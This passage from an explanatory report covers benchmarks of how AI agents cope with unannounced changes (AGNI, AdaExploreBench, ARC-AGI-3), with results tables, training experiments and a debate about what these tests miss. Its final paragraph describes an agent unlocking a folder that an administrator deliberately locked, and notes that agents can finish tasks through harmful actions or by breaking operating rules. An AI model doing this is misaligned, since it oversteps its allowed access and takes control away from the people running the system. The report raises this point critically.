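| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

On two harder collections, average success fell from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent. Performance on the ordinary tasks did not reliably predict performance on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the ordinary tasks but almost 13 points worse on the changed ones.

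The size of the drop depends on how Singh and colleagues chose the changes. They kept only changes that defeat the usual solution, whereas many changes to real software would not affect a given task. The figures therefore measure how agents cope after a change has broken their plan, not how often that happens. Singh and colleagues also required that GPT-5.5 could solve every changed task, which may favour it in the comparison.

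More reasoning usually helped. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5 per cent of the changed tasks at its low reasoning setting and 61.9 per cent at its high one, though Kimi-2.6 did best at its medium setting.

### Noticing and diagnosing

Singh and colleagues next used the instructions to tell the agents what had changed, but not how to respond. This recovered about 72 per cent of the lost performance on average, with a range of 59 to 82 per cent across models. The remaining loss comes from the difficulty of finding another way even when the agent knows what has changed.

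The agents without this help had often noticed that something was wrong. A GPT-5.5 judge read the records of their attempts and marked how far each one got:

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed its cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the plan | 77.5% | 47.1% |

When they recognised a change, GPT-5.5 found the cause almost every time and Grok-4.20 found it in about seven cases out of ten. The weaker models more often repeated a command that had already failed, and they gave up sooner. The judge was also GPT-5.5, so it may have followed attempts by the same model more easily, but GPT-5.5 also solved twice as many of the changed tasks.

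Characterising a novelty had added little in SAIL-ON, perhaps because a broad label does not help an agent decide what to do. Singh and colleagues' agents had to find a specific cause, and knowing that a folder is read-only leads almost directly to saving the file somewhere else.

### Training on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues also tried to use reinforcement learning to teach a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to adapt. They first trained it on 8,000 ordinary tasks, which raised its success on such tasks from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent. Its success on changed tasks rose only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent, so the gap between the two widened.

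They then replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half, so that the model trained on both forms of each task. Success rose to 29.5 per cent on new changed tasks and reached 59.8 per cent on ordinary ones. Here the extra preparation did not reduce performance in ordinary conditions, unlike the wide sets for the bus engines and the wide ranges that led a robot to crouch.

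The model improved further when it had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. After training with these labels, it solved 37.9 per cent of the changed tasks and 64.3 per cent of the ordinary ones. Extra rewards for good sequences of labels added at most one percentage point, and one such reward cut success on changed tasks to 25.1 per cent.

The same method, AGNI, generated the changes for both training and testing, so the model may have learned to expect the kinds of change that AGNI makes. On a harder collection of tasks, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7 per cent with ordinary training to 5.0 per cent with the mixed set, although a model this small had little chance on such tasks anyway.

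### Rules that drift

AGNI's changes are in place before the agent starts, but in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) the world changes while the agent is working. The agent has to learn a hidden rule for making decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing.

For example, the agent might work for a bank's fraud department and have to ignore, flag, delay or block each payment. It can see the payment's size, the account's age and several other facts, only some of which matter. Before each batch of payments, it can invent as many test cases as it chooses and see how well each of the four actions would have done.

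At some point the rule changes without notice. One fact stops mattering, another starts to matter, and a third reverses its effect. Large payments, for example, might go from suspicious to reassuring. The agent can discover the change only from worsening results or new test cases.

The agent knows that the rule belongs to one of four families. In the first, the relevant facts add up to a total. In the second, strong action is right only if every condition holds, and in the third, it is right if any condition holds. In the fourth, the facts have an order of priority. The rule stays in the same family when it changes. An agent can therefore start with a short, correct list of the forms a rule may take, whereas real fraud departments have no such list.

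Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 256 such episodes and scaled the scores so that random choices get 0 and the best possible choices get 100. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Score | Different test cases per episode | Accuracy in identifying the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 45 |
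| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10 |

The agents that did best were those that could identify what had changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used more test cases than any other agent, and repeated old ones more often after the change, but finished third.

When Wang and colleagues kept the rule unchanged throughout, the average score rose by 6.2 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, but GPT-6 Sol hardly improved. GPT-6 Sol therefore lost points mostly because it didn't understand the rule itself, and the drift lowered its score only slightly further.

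In another version, the agents could look back at the cases they had already decided, which the normal test hides. This raised the average by 9.4 points. The agents reasoned better when they were given evidence than when they had to choose what to test. People who do this kind of work usually keep their old files, so the normal test is harsher than real office work.

### Declared and silent novelty

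An agent in ARC-AGI-3 knows from the first move that it has everything to learn, whereas an agent in AGNI has no reason to think so. The gap between GPT-6.2's 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and AGNI's average of 53 per cent does not show that silent novelty is harder, because the newest models in AGNI are from an earlier generation, dating from the first half of 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 74.5 per cent in AGNI but only 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The two scores also measure different things, since an AGNI agent gets full marks for finishing within its limits, however many wrong turns it takes.

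A comparison within AGNI is more reliable because the same models attempted the same changed tasks with and without a warning. They did much better with the warning. But the warning specified exactly what had changed, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of knowing that the world is different from the benefit of knowing how it is different. Grok-4.20 recognised the change in four out of five attempts without a warning, so it probably gained mostly from learning what the change was.

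A calculation suggests why a familiar setting can mislead even a careful agent. Suppose a command to save a file fails with no explanation. The agent believes that 5 per cent of its commands contain a mistake and that one folder in 1,000 is read-only. After the first failure, the odds are 50 to 1 that it made a mistake, so rewriting the command is sensible. If the new version fails too, the odds fall to 2.5 to 1. After a third version fails, they are 8 to 1 that the folder is read-only.

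An agent that sends an identical command three times learns nothing, because the same mistake would fail every time. The weaker models tended to do this. A player in an unknown game does not start with 50 to 1 odds in favour of its old beliefs, so each surprise immediately counts as evidence about the rules.

A new setting also forces the agent to explore. An agent with a plan that has always worked has to interrupt it to look for changes, and will usually find none. HYDRA's false alarms showed how much such checks can hurt performance.

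Telling an agent that a world is new is not enough, though. The models of May 2026 had the same prompt as GPT-6, which told them the game was new, and they still played it as if it were Tetris. Later levels in ARC-AGI-3 also introduce mechanics that the earlier ones lacked, so the best agents must revise rules they have already learned. They know when a new level has begun, which is a useful warning.

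The published AGNI results include none of the models that scored above 97 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. AdaExploreBench, which is more recent, includes the smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, but not Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. How the strongest agents cope with silent changes is therefore still unknown. An informative experiment would be to change one rule in the middle of a level in a game that GPT-6.2 has already mastered, and count the moves the model needs to recover.

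### Who holds the list?

On an optimistic reading, these agents make lists made in advance less necessary. Nobody at OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra what a patrol or a rotating arm would do in a private game, and it found out in fewer moves than most people. Lehman and colleagues doubted that larger models and more data would be enough to handle unforeseen situations. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing that conjecture, and in six months models went from almost no success on it to almost complete success.

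Sceptics can answer that the surprises in these tests still come from families that somebody chose. Every ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a small grid, follows fixed rules and has a solution. ARC Prize itself points out that the games are closed-ended and do not represent the complexity of the real world. AGNI has four kinds of change, and AdaExploreBench has four families of rules that it reveals to the agent. Critics raised the same objection to SAIL-ON's novelty generators.

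As with SAIL-ON's hidden tests, the objection has less force against ARC-AGI-3 than against a robust planner, because the agent has to find the rules without the designers' list. An agent that succeeds has learned something real, even though the games cover a limited range. AdaExploreBench gives the agent the list, so its results are weaker evidence of how agents handle unforeseen rules. Even with the list, the best agents scored well below the maximum.

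The sceptics have a stronger case about what these tests leave out. In ARC-AGI-3, a player can undo many moves or restart a level. AGNI changes one thing at a time, and Singh and colleagues caution that their results do not establish reliable adaptation to several changes at once, in very long tasks or in open-ended use. Friction, in Clausewitz's sense, would combine all three conditions.

All three tests also guarantee that the agent can succeed, so none rewards it for stopping. Singh and colleagues would count an agent as having adapted if it restored write access to the read-only folder and finished the job. But on a company's server, an administrator may have locked that folder on purpose, and the agent ought to ask before unlocking it. Singh and colleagues note that an agent can complete a task through harmful actions or by breaking operating rules, and they want tests to assess how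 an agent behaves as well as whether it succeeds.
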